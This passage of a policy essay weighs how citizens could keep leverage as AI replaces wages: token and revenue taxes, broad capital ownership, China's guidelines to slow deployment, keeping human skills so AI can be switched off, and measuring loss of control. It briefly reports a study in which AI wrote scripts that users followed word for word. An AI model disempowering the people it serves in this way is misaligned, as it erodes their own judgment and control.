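A tax on AI could replace the revenue that governments lose when people stop earning wages. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the short pieces of text by which AI companies bill their customers. The tax would be a percentage of each customer's bill. The customer's country would collect it even if the AI runs elsewhere, so countries without AI companies would benefit too.

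An AI company could underreport the tokens it sold, so the cloud company that runs the AI would check the count. If it couldn't, the tax office would charge a standard rate for that type of AI. Inspectors would examine the system itself only as a last resort. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that reliable methods for checking the count and charging a standard rate don't exist yet.

They also accept that companies running AI on their own computers might escape the tax, and that the United States might retaliate, as it threatened over European digital services taxes. They suggest that a large group of countries, such as the European Union, could withstand that pressure.

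A larger problem is that they would exempt AI that businesses use to produce something else, to avoid discouraging investment. An insurer that replaced 500 claims handlers with AI would pay no token tax on it, although this is the kind of use that makes people lose their leverage.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) is less favorable to token taxes. In its model, much of the lasting profit from AI goes to the technology's owners. If they live abroad, taxes on computing power or tokens capture little of that profit, but a tax on AI companies' domestic revenue can capture it. A token tax charged as a percentage of every bill, including businesses' bills, would work much like a revenue tax, so the two proposals may be more similar than they seem.

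Wossnig also reports Dave Friedman's objections to a fixed charge per token, which the investor Mark Cuban had suggested. AI companies decide how to divide text into tokens, so they could reduce the count without doing less work. Token prices have also fallen by a factor of about 200 a year. At that rate, a fixed charge that starts at 10 percent of the price would be 20 times the price a year later. A percentage tax avoids this, but it would raise less money as prices fell unless people used far more AI.

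Delay would make taxation harder. In Wossnig's model, foreign owners acquire the country's capital faster if AI profits grow as automation spreads, so more of it would pass to them during any delay. Tax revenue, like oil revenue, would give citizens leverage only if they controlled it.

### Sharing ownership

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare policies for different stages of automation. Much like Restrepo, they expect that if AI can do all essential tasks, nearly all income will eventually go to the owners of the computers, robots and other equipment it runs on. They therefore argue that only sharing the ownership or profits of this equipment could still reduce inequality much. A government could give everyone capital, or use capital taxes to pay everyone an income that rises with capital income.

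Few people today own enough to live on. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues report United States values of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for shares in listed companies. If wages disappeared and ownership stayed as it is, income would be distributed much more like wealth.

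Paying people an income without giving them capital might not reduce wealth inequality. In Wossnig's simulations, taxes on wealth lowered the Gini coefficient for wealth from about 0.63 to about 0.15. An income tax that paid for a universal basic income left the coefficient almost unchanged.

Capital gives people more leverage than government benefits do, because they can sell it, invest it elsewhere or vote their shares. But people who have just lost their wages may have to sell their shares to pay rent, so governments would need to distribute capital before people became desperate, or restrict its sale. Shareholders can also have little control over the companies they own. And a government that no longer needs its citizens might seize their property.

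Broad ownership would also be hard to arrange in a country that owns little AI. Growiec and colleagues point out that inequality within such a country is the same whether the profits go to foreigners or to AI systems acting for themselves. In either case, the government has less to distribute.

### Slowing deployment

In October 2026 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued guidelines on AI and employment. According to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026), they contain 18 tasks, ranging from training programs to early warnings of job losses. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* reports that, under the guidelines, AI should be used first in dangerous work and in sectors short of workers, and officials should manage the scope, pace and intensity of its use in industries that employ many people.

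The Chinese text, printed in the Phoenix (凤凰网) article *国务院办公厅发文：减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响* (2026), also encourages companies to try a "buffer period" in which they warn affected workers and help them find other jobs. Where companies need official approval to enter a market, reviewers are to assess the employment risk of AI projects that could eliminate many jobs.

In *China's AI Jobs Problem*, Farquharson (2026) notes that such a clear call to slow adoption is new for such an authoritative body, but that Chinese policy still strongly favors spreading AI. Chinese companies face weak demand and want to cut costs. Many economists there fear that layoffs would weaken demand further and lead to even more automation, and one warns that social security reform could take ten to twenty years.

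Companies may not voluntarily hold back from replacing workers with AI, even when they would all gain by holding back. Suppose a company saves $20,000 a year by replacing a worker, who then spends $30,000 less. If that loss is spread evenly across 100 companies, the one that laid her off loses only $300 in sales. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) concludes that neither bargaining between companies and their workers nor agreements among companies would solve this problem. Severance pay would help, but only fully replacing the lost income would remove the problem. China's voluntary buffer period is therefore likely to have less effect than a legal requirement.

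A slower pace would keep employers dependent on workers for longer and give people time to retrain or demand a share of ownership. But a country that slowed down alone could lose business to others, and people could waste the extra time. The economist Cai Fang, quoted in Yicai Global, wants governments to prepare institutions before the effects of AI are felt. Chinese workers can't vote their government out or form independent unions, so the guidelines may protect their jobs without giving them much more influence.

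### Keeping human skills

Sahoo proposes that long-term public institutions should have budgets that politicians can change only with a large majority, and that people should deliberate on the most important decisions themselves, even if AI would decide faster. A country can credibly threaten to switch an AI system off only if it has enough people who can run its courts, hospitals and power grid.

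Keeping people in practice is inefficient, as Sahoo accepts. A hospital that kept surgeons in practice might have to let them operate on patients whom an AI would treat more safely, and few patients would volunteer. Competing governments would also be tempted to save the money this takes. Requiring an official to approve each AI decision would not be enough, because she could sign everything without developing her own judgment.

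Skilled people could also replace a shrinking share of AI's work as AI became more productive. If AI made an economy ten times as productive, output would fall by about 90% when people took over again, even if they had forgotten nothing. A country could realistically maintain human skills for essentials such as food, electricity and law. That might be enough to survive a dispute with the owners of AI, but not to do without AI for long.

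### Measuring human influence

People are more likely to act in time if they can see their influence declining. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports the first large-scale study of how real conversations with AI might disempower users. In some conversations, AI wrote complete scripts for personal decisions, and people seemed to follow them word for word. In user-submitted feedback, potentially disempowering conversations became more common over time, though the researchers don't know why. The study concerns individuals, but people who think for themselves could still lose control of their government.

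*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set attainable goals, change them, and reliably achieve them, a definition that also works for groups. A person or group can lose control at one level and keep it at another. For example, a town that lets AI run its buses no longer decides when each bus leaves, but it is still in control if residents can vote for cheaper fares and get them.

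Researchers could test reversibility by checking whether policy still changes after voters replace a government, how often company owners overrule their AI managers, and whether a hospital or tax office can work for a week with its AI switched off. Labor's share of income would not measure most of this, because people could lose control of their government while they still had jobs, or keep control of it without jobs.

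These tests would be hard to do well. Voters sometimes choose a new government that wants much the same policies as the old one, and a hospital could prepare for a test week by postponing operations. Governments and companies that were gaining power over people would also have little reason to publish bad results, so the tests would have to start while independent researchers could still insist on access.
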